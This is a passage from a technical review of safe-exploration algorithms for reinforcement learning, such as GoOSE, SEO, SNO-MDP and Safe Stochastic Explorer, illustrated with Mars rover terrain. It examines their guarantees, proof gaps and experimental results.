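R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ optimistic set ⊆ Ŝ_t ⊆ R̄_0(S_0)

The middle relation is new. It means the agent has already certified every state the oracle could still propose, so it no longer needs to measure q.

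The theorem holds for any priority function. A bad one that sends the agent away from the goal makes it take more readings, but can't make it unsafe or keep it exploring forever. GoOSE explores only in response to the oracle's proposals, so it approaches the worst case only if those proposals require it to explore nearly everything.

A corollary extends the oracle's guarantees to the safe setting. Suppose the oracle is deterministic, meaning the same observations always lead to the same proposal. Then there is a fixed set S, between the two reference sets, such that the proposals the agent ends up visiting are the ones the oracle would have made if it had been given S from the start. If a planner provably finds the best state in any set, adding GoOSE gives a planner that finds the best state in S and requires at most t* readings of q.

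The corollary seems to require that removing states the oracle did not choose leaves its choice unchanged, a condition Turchetta and colleagues do not state. The oracle's early proposals come from an optimistic set that is larger than S, and without this condition they may not match the choices it would make from S. An oracle that picks the state with the highest estimated reward meets the condition, but one that picks the state nearest the middle of the set it receives does not.

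To prove the theorem for any priority, Turchetta and colleagues had to change one step of SafeMDP's proof. SafeMDP's proof relies on measuring the widest expander every time. GoOSE measures the widest of a small group near the goal, and there may be much wider expanders elsewhere. The new proof therefore counts readings state by state. Suppose the agent has measured a state n times and its width is now w. Widths never grow, so the state was at least this wide before each of those readings, and the information limit gives

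n · w² ≤ C · β_t · γ_t

Once n reaches T = C · β · γ / ε², the width is at most ε and GoOSE never measures that state again. If Ŝ_t has m states and does not grow, the agent knows them all to within ε after at most m · T readings, taken in any order. After that, either Ŝ_t has to grow or the agent has nothing left to learn.

In the example with 1,000 states, the bound is again about 430,000 readings. Later work proves that the factor of 1,000 is unnecessary, as the previous section argued. For continuous state spaces, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) derived a bound without the factor in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*. Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) extended it to finite sets of points certified with GoOSE's operators in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*. Their proof is for a problem without paths, but the number of readings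 does not depend on how states are linked, so the bound should also hold on a map.

Prajapat and colleagues also present their result as the first to allow any sampling rule that avoids states already known to within ε, and say that earlier methods had to measure the most uncertain state. SafeMDP's proof does require this, but GoOSE's proof counts measurements at each state, which already works for any order of measurement. The GoOSE algorithm still picks the candidate with the widest confidence interval.

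### Tests on artificial maps and on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and with SEO, which Wachi and colleagues published in 2018. SEO plans a route that collects as much reward as possible while staying safe. To direct SEO toward a goal, Turchetta and colleagues set rewards that increased closer to the goal. They measured how many readings each method needed to find its first safe path to the goal, the total travel cost of exploration, and the computation time per iteration.

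The first test used 800 artificial worlds, 100 for each of eight sizes, from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 cells. Each world had one start and one goal. Turchetta and colleagues drew a safety value for each move from a GP with mean 0.6, variance 1 and a length scale of 2 cells, and set the threshold at 0, so about 27 per cent of moves were unsafe. An unsafe move put the agent in a failure state.

GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer readings than SafeMDP. One might expect a larger reduction, since a direct route across a 90 by 90 map touches fewer than 200 of its 8,100 cells. The reduction was probably smaller partly because SafeMDP's count also stopped at the first path, so SafeMDP did not have to explore the whole map. GoOSE also has to measure the ground around its route and rule out routes that turn out to be blocked.

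The second test used height maps of 16 places on Mars, each 100 to 150 squares on a side, with four pairs of start and goal per map, or 64 scenarios in all. The squares were 10 metres wide, compared with one metre in the SafeMDP test. The maps therefore covered one to one and a half kilometres. The results, as percentages of SafeMDP's, were:

| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Readings until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
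| Travel cost of exploration | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE took the fewest readings and the least computing time. Assuming each iteration takes one reading, GoOSE's total computing time was about 11 per cent of SafeMDP's, and SEO's was about twice SafeMDP's. SEO is slow because it solves two complete planning problems at every step, while GoOSE adds only a path search to find the priorities.

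SEO needed about one-eighteenth as much travel as GoOSE. SafeMDP's run in the earlier Mars experiment took at most 57 days of driving. Applied to that upper limit, the same ratios would give about a week for GoOSE and ten hours for SEO. For a rover with an instant sensor, SEO's result looks much better.

SEO travels the least because it plans its movements to keep distances short. GoOSE is designed to take few readings and, like SafeMDP, picks the candidate with the widest confidence interval, however far away it is. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving states lower priority the farther they are from the agent. This would keep the guarantee, since the theorem holds for any priority, but they did not test it.

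SEO may never find a path to the goal even if one exists, because it does not set out to learn about safety and takes measurements only along its route. Suppose a ridge separates the agent from the goal, and the only pass is off to the side, behind uncertified ground. GoOSE measures the ground leading to the pass because the pass is on the best remaining path in the optimistic set. SEO has no rule that makes it take those measurements, so it can stay at the foot of the ridge, at the certified point closest to the goal. The results do not show how often this happened.

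The slope constraint in the Mars test has a sign error. Turchetta and colleagues define the safety value of a move as its steepness, |H(s) − H(s′)| / d(s, s′), and require it to be at least −tan⁻¹(25°). An absolute value is never negative, so every move would pass. The safety value should be minus the steepness, and the limit should be −tan 25°, which allows a rise or fall of at most 4.7 metres per 10-metre step. The experiments presumably used the correct version.

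The percentages are geometric means over all the runs, which limits the influence of a few extreme cases. The paper gives no absolute numbers for the Mars test, no measure of variation between scenarios, and no count of unsafe moves for any of the methods. Counting unsafe moves over the 864 runs would have tested the fixed β of 3 far better than the single run behind the SafeMDP result.

### Later comparisons

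The most recent test involving GoOSE, by Shinde and colleagues, mainly concerns moves with random outcomes. Their agent reached its goal in all 80 trials, on eight maps of roughly 6,500 states each, while a GoOSE-based agent that ignored the randomness did so in 35 per cent of trials. Their agent uses GoOSE's scheme for choosing measurements, but with a much simpler priority, the straight-line distance to the goal. Its success fits the theorem's claim that any priority will eventually work. Shinde and colleagues did not test whether using shortest-path distance would have required fewer measurements.

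Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues simplify the choice of measurement further. They tune two settings of the program that steers a model racing car, while avoiding any pair that would make the lap time too long. There are 10,000 possible pairs, and the safety value is the negative lap time. Their algorithm, COAT-MPC, sets its goal to the pair in the optimistic set with the highest upper bound. Among the certified pairs whose width is at least ε, it then tries the one closest to that goal. It uses no priority levels and does not check whether a measurement could certify anything.

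They compared COAT-MPC with SafeOpt, which expands its safe set in every direction, but did not run GoOSE:

| | COAT-MPC | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Laps until it stopped, in simulation | 28 | 70 |
| Laps over the limit, in simulation | 0 | 1.8 |
| Best lap time, in simulation | 4.68 s | 4.71 s |
| Laps until it stopped, on the real car | 21.7 | 70 |
| Laps over the limit, on the real car | 0.33 | 5.33 |
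| Best lap time, on the real car | 6.49 s | 6.52 s |

These are averages over five runs in simulation and three on the car. The 70 laps were the experiment's budget, and COAT-MPC had a rule for stopping early, so the difference in laps overstates its advantage. Still, it found settings at least as good in fewer than half the laps, which supports exploring towards a goal.

It is less clear whether the simpler rule would suit a rover. There is no terrain between two settings, so the closest pair is a sensible place to look. On a map, the certified square closest to the goal may lie at the foot of a cliff. COAT-MPC's rule would have the rover measure that square, and then its neighbours, until it knew them all to within ε. GoOSE would not measure the square once its upper bound was too low to certify anything beyond it.

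SageMPC, which Prajapat and colleagues built for vehicles with realistic dynamics, has a stopping rule that could be added to GoOSE. At each step it compares the best destination the agent can reach within the region certified safe with the best one in the optimistic set. Once the certified destination is at least as good, further exploration cannot help, so the agent goes there and stops. A GoOSE agent could use the same comparison to check whether the first path it finds is the shortest, which is the case if no path through the optimistic set is shorter.

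*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports the least favourable results for GoOSE. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues ran it on three safe optimisation tasks, where the agent can switch between any two certified settings, and it did not always need fewer readings than SafeOpt. It did badly on a one-dimensional problem and on tuning the controller of a simulated quadcopter. In the original paper, however, GoOSE beat SafeOpt on 40 one-dimensional and 10 two-dimensional problems. Part of the difference may be that the quantity to maximise in those problems was the safety value itself, so a promising setting was also likely to be safe.

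Hübotter and colleagues identify two weaknesses in GoOSE. It considers only readings that could certify a new state in a single step, so it can miss readings that would help only after several steps. It also pursues each proposal until it has certified it or ruled it out. If the oracle proposes a state that is far away and not very good, GoOSE may reduce the uncertainty of every state in the seed to ε before ruling out the proposal, which can take many rounds on a large domain. Their own method chooses the reading that gives the most information about all the settings that could still be the best, so it never commits to a single proposal.

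The second weakness matters less when only one fixed destination will do, as in the Mars test, than when a rover has a list of interesting rocks. If the oracle always suggests the most interesting rock, the rover can spend weeks trying to reach one behind a ridge while others lie close to ground already certified safe. GoOSE leaves the choice of goal entirely to the oracle, so the oracle has to account for how hard each rock will be to reach.

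## Earning reward inside the certified region

A rover collecting samples has a harder task than one sent to a fixed destination because it doesn't know which squares are safe or which are worth visiting. Each move it uses to find out could have taken it to a good square it already knows.

Here each state also has an unknown reward r(s), which the agent observes with noise and models with a second GP. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by ρᵏ, where the discount factor ρ is just below 1. (The usual symbol in the papers is γ, but this report uses γ for information capacity.) With ρ = 0.9, staying on a square that gives a reward of 0.6 per step has a total value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If the agent reaches that square ten steps later, those rewards have only 35 per cent of that value.

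SafeMDP certifies all the states it can before pursuing reward, so while exploring it collects only the reward in states it happens to visit. An agent that stays in its initial safe set may miss the highest reward. The difficulty is deciding which states of unknown safety are worth certifying.

### Mixing hopeful and cautious values

Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, described this as a three-way trade-off between learning which states are safe, learning the rewards and using what the agent already knows. At every step, their algorithm, called SEO in the GoOSE tests, sorts the states into safe, unsafe and uncertain, then solves two planning problems. One treats all uncertain states as unsafe and gives each state a cautious value J̄, and the other treats them all as safe and gives an optimistic value Ĵ. Both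 add a bonus for states whose reward the agent has rarely measured.

The agent then moves to the neighbouring state in Ŝ_t with the highest value of

J̄ + η(Ĵ − J̄)

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. The difference Ĵ − J̄ is what the agent stands to gain if the uncertain ground turns out to be safe. Suppose moving left has J̄ = Ĵ = 6, while moving right, towards uncertain ground, has J̄ = 5 and Ĵ = 8. With η = 0.5, moving right scores 6.5 and the agent goes right. With η = 0.3, it scores 5.9 and the agent goes left. The user has to choose η, and nothing in the theory determines it.

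As described earlier, the agent can get stuck at the edge of its certified region. The definition of "unsafe" adds another obstacle because it includes certified states with no certified way back yet. In the six-state example, C would count as unsafe in round 2, and even the hopeful plan would exclude any reward beyond it. C becomes attractive only if the agent happens to certify D for some other reason.

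The accompanying theorem is weak. It shows that the mixed value the agent computes eventually comes close to the same mixture of the best hopeful and best cautious values, but not that the agent's actual reward comes close to the best achievable. Wachi and colleagues describe it as only an asymptotic consistency result.

The experiments used 100 random 30 by 30 grids and two Martian sites. On Mars, the reward was 1 inside a region of scientific interest and 0 elsewhere. The second site was a 1.75-kilometre square near Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover.

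| Method | Random grids (best possible = 1) | First Mars site | Holden Crater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | 0.77 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.74 | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.70 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.84 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 1.00 | 63 | 458 |

On the random grids, the lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is small compared with the variation between runs, which is around 0.2. At Holden Crater, most of the loss came from not knowing the reward. Knowing every slope in advance would have raised the reward only from 67 to 78, while also knowing where the interesting region lay would have raised it to 458.

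### Two phases: SNO-MDP

Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP handles safety and reward in two phases. In the first, the agent expands its safe region as in SafeMDP, but measures both q and r on the way to each target. In the second, it stops expanding and collects reward inside the region it has certified. Because that region is now fixed, the agent can ignore its remaining uncertainty about safety and solve an ordinary reward problem.

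For the second phase, the agent assigns each state the highest plausible reward:

U_t(s) = μ_t^r(s) + √α_t · σ_t^r(s)

The superscript r marks the GP for reward, and α_t plays the same role as β_t does for safety. The agent then solves

J(s) = max over next states s′ in Ŝ of [U_t(s′) + ρ · J(s′)]

where s′ must be one move from s. It can do this by value iteration, which starts from a guess for J and applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

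Using the highest plausible reward makes the agent explore. Suppose one square gives a reward of 0.6 and the plausible range for another is 0.1 to 0.8. The agent goes to the second square and measures its reward. If the true value is 0.4, the top of the range soon drops below 0.6 and the agent returns to the first square. The agent can be optimistic about reward because a mistake wastes a few steps at most, whereas a mistake about safety could lose the rover.

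The weakness is the length of the first phase, which under SafeMDP's stopping rule goes on even if the ground beyond is worthless.

### When to stop proving safety

Wachi and Sui's remedy is a test called ES², for Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety. After each trip to an expander, the agent does the following:

1. It imagines that it can enter the whole optimistic set.
2. It gives every state outside Ŝ_t the highest plausible reward, and every state inside Ŝ_t the lowest.
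3. It computes the best policy under these assumptions.
4. It checks where that policy leads from each state in Ŝ_t. If the next state is always in Ŝ_t, it ends the first phase. Otherwise it continues exploring.

The assumptions favour leaving. If staying is still the better choice, the agent has little reason to certify more ground.

Suppose an agent in a row of seven cells can move left, move right or stay put. It has certified cells 0 to 3 and visited cells 1 to 3.

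| Cell | Status | Plausible reward | Reward used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certified, unvisited | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Certified | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Certified | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Certified | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Undecided | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Undecided | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | Undecided | 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 |

With ρ = 0.9, an agent in cell 3 that returns to cell 2 and stays gets 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it goes out to cell 6 and stays, it gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.33. The best policy leaves the certified region, so the agent continues exploring.

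Suppose later readings of q rule out cell 6. The best plan that leaves the certified region is then to stay in cell 5, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.9. Going back to cell 2 is worth 6, so the agent stops exploring before it has determined whether cells 4 and 5 are safe.

The set of states the policy leads to should contain every state that is the next state from at least one state in Ŝ_t, and the proofs use this meaning. The printed definition instead requires each one to be the next state from every state in Ŝ_t. Few maps have such a state, so the set would usually be empty and the test would pass immediately.

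A more serious problem arises in the second phase, where SNO-MDP with ES² restricts the agent to the states that the test policy leads to. In the example, these are cells 1 and 2. Cell 0 is certified and might give a reward of 0.85, but the test assigned it 0.2, so the agent never goes there. The agent can earn at most 0.7 × 10 = 7 from cell 1, while moving to cell 0 and staying would earn 8.5. This contradicts a lemma in the optimality proof that the agent's optimistic estimate is at least the true optimal value.

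If the agent could use all of Ŝ_t in the second phase, it would try cell 0 and find the reward. A smaller gap would remain on two-dimensional maps. A shorter path to a certified square can run through undecided squares, and if the test undervalues the reward at that certified square, the agent would stop exploring and take a longer path.

### Weighting by the chance of being safe

ES² treats an undecided state as enterable even if it is almost certainly dangerous, so a slim chance of a high reward can keep the agent exploring for a long time. The practical variant, P-ES², takes the probability of safety from the GP:

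p(s) = Φ((μ(s) − h)/σ(s))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the imagined problem, a move to s succeeds with probability p(s). Otherwise the agent falls into an absorbing state that pays nothing forever. The rest of the test is the same. None of this affects the agent's real safety, because it still enters only certified states.

Wachi and Sui give no near-optimality guarantee for P-ES². Its formula applies the safety probability at every step, even when the agent stays where it is, although a cell's safety doesn't change over time. Suppose that in the example, before the agent ruled out cell 6, cells 4, 5 and 6 each had a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If each risk is counted once and the three are independent, the trip to cell 6 is worth about 7.2, compared with 6 for going back. Under P-ES² the trip is worth only about 5.3, so the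 agent stops exploring. The formula also leaves out the reward the agent would collect in cell 2 if it found cell 4 unsafe and turned round.

### The near-optimality theorem

Without early stopping, the theorem compares the agent with the best policy confined to the lower reference set R̄_ε(S_0), the ground that an agent is sure to certify if it learns safety values to within ε. Let V* be the value of that policy and V the value of the agent's own. With high probability, at all but t* time steps,

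V(s_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − V_max · (δ + Σ/R_max)

where Σ = ½ √(C · α_{t*} · γ^r_{t*} / t*) and V_max = R_max/(1 − ρ).

R_max is the highest possible reward, γ^r is the information capacity for the reward function, and C is the constant from the SafeMDP theorem, computed here with the noise in the reward measurements. t* is the limit on exploration steps that includes the map's diameter. The first error term, δ, accounts for the chance that the safety guarantee fails, and the second accounts for the agent's remaining uncertainty about reward.

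Suppose R_max = 1, ρ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, α = 6.25, γ^r = 10 and the noise is 0.1. V_max is then 100. If t* is 10,000, the error is 5 + 5.2 = 10.2, so the agent is guaranteed to come within about 10 per cent of V_max.

The proof treats Σ as a limit on the uncertainty about reward in every state, but the information bound it relies on limits only the average uncertainty over states the agent has measured. The reward in a certified state that the agent has never visited, like cell 0, can remain very uncertain no matter how many measurements the agent takes elsewhere. The usual argument for optimistic agents would presumably give a sound proof by limiting how often rewards can fall short of the agent's optimistic estimates.

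The theorem for ES² has the same form, with t* replaced by the step at which the test passes, so stopping earlier weakens the guarantee. If the agent in the numerical example stopped after 100 steps, the bound would allow an error of 57 out of 100. Wachi and Sui describe ES² as preserving near-optimality, but a bound this loose is not very informative, even apart from the problem with cell 0.

### Experiments with SNO-MDP

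The first test used random worlds on a 20 by 20 grid. Wachi and Sui set β to 2, α to 3 and ρ to 0.99, and let the agent observe the reward and safety of its own state and neighbouring states. SNO-MDP with ES² reached the best possible reward after switching to the second phase. The 2018 method sometimes got stuck at a lower reward because it had not expanded its safe region enough. P-ES² converged faster than ES².

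No method took an unsafe action, but the task is much easier when an agent can read a neighbouring square's safety before entering it, because the agent then has little need to extrapolate.

The second test used a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with a 25-degree slope limit and a smooth random reward. The figures are total reward over the run, as a share of what an agent that knew everything would have earned:

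| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| Wachi and colleagues (2018) | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Again, no method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less reward than the 2018 method, even though its optimality guarantee is stronger. That guarantee excludes the exploration phase, while the experiment counted reward from the start. Most of SNO-MDP's advantage here comes from stopping exploration early. Wachi and Sui give no measure of variation, and the result is for one site.

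When Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) tried to reproduce these results in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, they had to change SNO-MDP's settings, including raising β to 4.1. Under the formula in the SNO-MDP paper, this widens the range from about 1.4 standard deviations to 2. On a different piece of Martian terrain, with a 29-degree limit, SNO-MDP with ES² still entered one unsafe state while expanding its region. This fits the earlier evidence that a fixed multiplier of about two is unreliable.

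### Successors

Murali and colleagues keep SNO-MDP's two phases but do not use a GP. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates reward and safety by a weighted average of nearby readings, and it needs only a Lipschitz constant, not a norm bound B. The first phase ends only when the agent has estimated the safety of every certified state to a set accuracy. The same readings determine the reward, so this stopping rule largely avoids the gap in SNO-MDP's proof.

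In exchange, averaging over neighbours adds an error of up to L times the averaging distance, which more data can't remove. With the paper's settings of L = 0.08, distance 1 and ρ = 0.99, the bound on the shortfall can never be less than 16, out of a maximum of 100 if rewards go up to 1.

On the Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and earned a mean reward of 0.98 in the second phase, against 0.57 for SNO-MDP. The claim that it certified nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful, because the reported count is 1,979 and the 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe. ES² is also designed to certify no more states than it needs, so a smaller region is not in itself a failure.

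*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) changes the problem more substantially by giving the agent sensors that report features of the squares around it, such as the distance to an obstacle. The agent learns how these features relate to safety and reward, so safety no longer has to vary smoothly across the map. This handles cliffs and walls if the features reveal them and the assumed form of the relationship is right.

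Their algorithm, SPO-LF, also drops the separate safety phase. It pursues reward from the start and expands the safe region only when its preferred move is uncertified. On a 25 by 25 grid, it took no unsafe actions and reached a near-optimal policy sooner than two-phase methods given the same features. Because it explores only as reward requires, it is not guaranteed to eventually certify the whole region that it could.

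*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduces MASE, which replaces the return check with an emergency stop. If the agent has no action it can certify as safe, it stops and restarts from a safe state, with a penalty that discourages it from returning to that position. This lets the agent use almost any reinforcement learning algorithm to pursue reward. In simulated robot tasks, MASE never exceeded its safety limit but earned a lower final reward than less cautious methods. The limit was a total cost of 20 per episode, so a single unsafe step did not count as failure. MASE also assumes that the emergency stop is always available, which leaves out the hardest part of the Mars problem, where nobody can rescue the rover.

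*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), uses the same two phases on a much smaller scale. Its method, PLS, first trains a policy only on recorded data. The policy takes two numbers as input, a target for reward and a target for safety cost. PLS then uses GPs to find which pairs of targets are safe, and then which safe pair earns the most reward.

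Searching over two target numbers is far easier than searching over a map. In nine simulated robot tasks, PLS was the only one of seven methods to meet the safety limit every time, and it earned the highest reward of the safe methods in seven of the tasks. It limits the expected total cost of an episode, so it can't guarantee that every state is safe. Even with the best pair of targets, its performance is limited by the policy trained beforehand.

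Shinde and colleagues also treat both safety and performance as unknown, but their agent looks for one good final state and doesn't try to maximise reward along the way.

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) also keeps a safety limit on every step, but the agent must learn where its actions lead. It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and it requires at least one known safe action in every state. On Mars, the rover would need to know a safe move from every square before it set off, not just from the squares in the seed.

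## When moves are random or the transitions are unknown

So far the rover has always ended up in the cell it was heading for, but on sand or ice it may skid. Shinde and colleagues designed Safe Stochastic Explorer for this case. In their finite-state test, a rover that tries to move up one cell gets there with probability 0.35. Otherwise it ends up one cell to the left or right of its target, with probability 0.325 each, and the other directions work the same way. The agent knows these probabilities and always knows which cell it is in.

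### A safe path with a dangerous neighbour

Suppose the rover's surroundings look like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | – | – | – | F | – |
| Row 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| Row 0 | seed | seed | seed | seed | crater |

The seed also covers column 0 and several rows below row 0, and the rover can wait in any cell. Cells with a letter have a certificate, and cells with a dash have none.

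If every move went as planned, all six lettered cells would pass SafeMDP's return check, since A, B, C and D are one move from the seed and the rover can return from E and F through D. The rover could start in column 3, drive up to C, take a reading and drive back down, crossing only safe cells.

With skidding, the move up ends in D with probability 0.325, and a move down from D ends in the crater with probability 0.325. The round trip therefore ends in the crater about 11 per cent of the time, even though every cell on the planned route is safe.

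### Getting back despite skids

Safe Stochastic Explorer changes the return check. For a certified set S and a set X of cells that the agent has already cleared, one step of the new check is

r(S, X) = X ∪ {s in S : some action from s has a positive chance of leading into X and no chance of leading out of S}

The agent applies this repeatedly, as in SafeMDP, with the enlarged set in place of X. In the example, A, B and C pass because a move down from any of them always ends in the seed. D fails because a move down could end in the crater and every other move could end in a cell without a certificate. E passes because a move left ends in D, F or the seed, and F passes because a move down ends in C, D or E.

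But E and F should not have passed, since their moves can strand the rover in D. The agent therefore repeats the whole calculation with only the remaining cells in place of S, which removes E and F. A third run changes nothing, so the check stops, leaving A, B, C and the seed.

In the final set, every cell has an action that keeps the rover inside the set and has some chance of bringing it closer to cleared ground. Because the set is finite, the rover gets back with probability one and in a finite number of moves on average, but no fixed number of moves guarantees its return.

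Certifying one more cell can let several others pass. Suppose the agent certifies G, the cell in row 2 of column 3. A move left from D now ends in C, G or the seed, so D passes, and so do E, F and G. From D the rover needs about 2.1 moves on average to get home.

The printed definition requires a fixed sequence of actions that leads home, which is too strict. After moving left from D and then down, the rover may be in B or back in D. The only safe move from D is left, but moving left from B could put the rover in a cell without a certificate. The rover therefore has to choose each action after seeing where it landed, and the sets that the operator builds allow this.

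### Getting in

Under the arrival check, the agent may make a move only if every cell it could land in has passed the return check. Without G, the agent may not move up from column 3, because it could land in B, C or D, and D has not passed. It may move up from column 2, because it could land only in A, B or C, which have all passed. Those three cells then join the safe-and-returnable set.

The rover can then enter C only by aiming for a cell next to it, such as B, and skidding, which takes about three attempts on average. Shinde and colleagues use a planner that assumes each move ends in its most likely landing, and plans again when the rover ends up elsewhere. If the planner also rejects every move that could land somewhere unsafe, as safety requires, it finds no route to C, because no permitted move has C as its most likely landing. An agent that needed a reading in C could get stuck.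 Shinde and colleagues allow for better planners, and one that accounts for all the possible landings would solve this.

The two checks also address Moldovan and Abbeel's objection that a move may be acceptable once but disastrous if the agent keeps repeating it. As long as the certificates are right, the permitted moves cannot end on unsafe ground, so repeating them adds no risk. The drawback is that the checks forbid a move with a one-in-a-million chance of skidding onto uncertified ground, just as they forbid one with a one-in-three chance.

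### The finite-state test

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials on eight maps with cells a quarter of a unit wide. By their formula, an isolated hazard is unsafe only within half a unit of its centre, so a sideways skid of one cell can take the agent from a safe cell into an unsafe one. For comparison, they used a version of GoOSE that checks the GP's estimate for the next intended cell and plans again if that cell looks unsafe, but does not check the other cells where the move might end.

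| | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state | Average number of states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

The result shows how much an agent loses by ignoring skids this large. It is weaker evidence of how the method compares with others that allow for randomness, because the test included none. Shinde and colleagues also did not run a version without the return check, so the contribution of each operator is unknown. With no violations in 80 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

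### Continuous maps

On a continuous map, a skidding rover can end up anywhere around its target. Shinde and colleagues model the landing error as Gaussian. They use the GP to approximate the mean and standard deviation of the safety value over all possible landing points and allow a move if the mean minus β standard deviations is at least h. The formulas work only for the squared-exponential kernel.

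This requirement is weaker than the one for the finite case. Gaussian errors are unbounded, so no move can guarantee a safe landing. If the safety value over the landings is roughly Gaussian, a move that barely passes with β = 2 lands on unsafe ground about 2.3 per cent of the time. This version also has no return check.

The main test used the same eight maps, with 425 runs per method. Each step was 0.5 units long, and the landing error had a standard deviation of about 0.32 units in each direction. Two of the methods could lower β to as little as 1.45 when they got stuck.

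| | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Modified GoOSE, lowering β | 48.24% | 51.29% | 0.5% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.35% | 6.82% | 22.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, lowering β | 88.47% | 9.88% | 1.6% |

Lowering β cut the number of unfinished runs from 97 to 7. Of the 90 extra runs that finished, 77 reached the goal and 13 entered an unsafe state, or about one extra failure for every six extra successes. That may be acceptable for a robot in a pantry, but not for a rover that nobody can repair.

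Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen GP settings. When they fitted the length scales to dense samples of each map, the fitted values were so short that the agent became too cautious, and they had to increase them slightly. An agent exploring unknown terrain would not have these samples.

They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that has to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping any too far. Over 55 trials, the arm succeeded in 81.8 per cent and tipped an object too far in 3.6 per cent. The version that ignores randomness succeeded in 36.4 per cent and tipped an object too far in 50.9 per cent. When the method assumed slightly more randomness, the arm never tipped an object too far, and its success rate fell to 76.4 per cent.

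The paper lists several limitations. The user needs enough prior knowledge to set L, the GP's parameters and the amount of randomness, although cautious guesses reduce performance without compromising safety. A coarse grid requires a larger L, which makes the agent more cautious. The continuous version can get stuck, and a length scale that is too long can make it unsafe. With several objects, the arm can move only where it is safe with respect to all of them, and this region can shrink as the objects move. The method also does not account for collisions between objects.

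### Ignorance is different from randomness

In the arm's test, the randomness in the model stands for what the agent doesn't know about the objects. The objects do not really behave at random; a heavy bottle, for example, responds in much the same way to every similar push.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why this substitution can be dangerous. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. Averaging the two cases gives a model in which each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover at the bottom would be sure to get out if it kept trying. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck permanently. In their Mars simulation, a safety constraint based on the averaged model did as badly as no constraint, even when the required probability of return was 0.98.

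The return operator has the same weakness because it relies on repeated attempts. Its guarantee holds if each skid is independent of the earlier ones. If a patch of ice always pushes the rover the same way, trying again does not help.

Moldovan and Abbeel give another example, in which the way home from some place is either up or to the left, with equal probability. A way home certainly exists, but the rover doesn't know which it is, so going to that place is unsafe. An agent that doesn't know where its moves lead therefore needs a single plan for getting back that works in every case it still considers possible.

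### Learning where moves lead

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, apply this principle when moves are deterministic but unknown. The agent observes exactly where each move ends, and there is no safety value q. A state is safe if the agent can be sure of returning from it to the seed.

The Lipschitz constants L_s and L_a limit how much the next state can change with the starting state and the action, respectively. If taking action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then taking action a in state s must lead to a state within L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′) of s″. Each observed move gives such a limit, and the possible next states are those that satisfy all of them. The agent adds a state to its safe set once that state has an action whose possible next states are all safe.

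One of their simulations has a robot jumping along a line. The ground is dry between −3 and 3 and gets muddier on both sides, until the robot can no longer move at all at 9 or −9. Here L_s is 3. Suppose the robot has jumped from 3 by −3 and landed at 0. From 4, the same jump must end within 3 of 0, which is all dry ground, so the robot knows it can get back from 4 before it has ever been there. (The jump would actually end at 1.5.)

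The agent chooses its next experiment by estimating how many possible landings a new move would rule out, over all states and actions, and dividing by the number of actions needed to reach and make that move. SafeMDP's rule doesn't account for travel. In both simulations, the agent enlarged its safe set more efficiently than the other methods Bıyık and colleagues tested. On hilly ground, one of these methods, which aimed directly for the largest immediate growth of the safe set, stayed near one edge of its range from about the 220th action to the 2,000th.

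Because the observations are exact, the safety guarantee is certain if the constants are right. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that it would not hold with random disturbances or with constants estimated along the way. Their definition of safety is also narrower than a threshold on q, since a slope that damages an instrument but lets the rover drive home would count as safe. Both simulations have a one-dimensional state, and the number of states on the edge of the safe set grows exponentially with the dimension.

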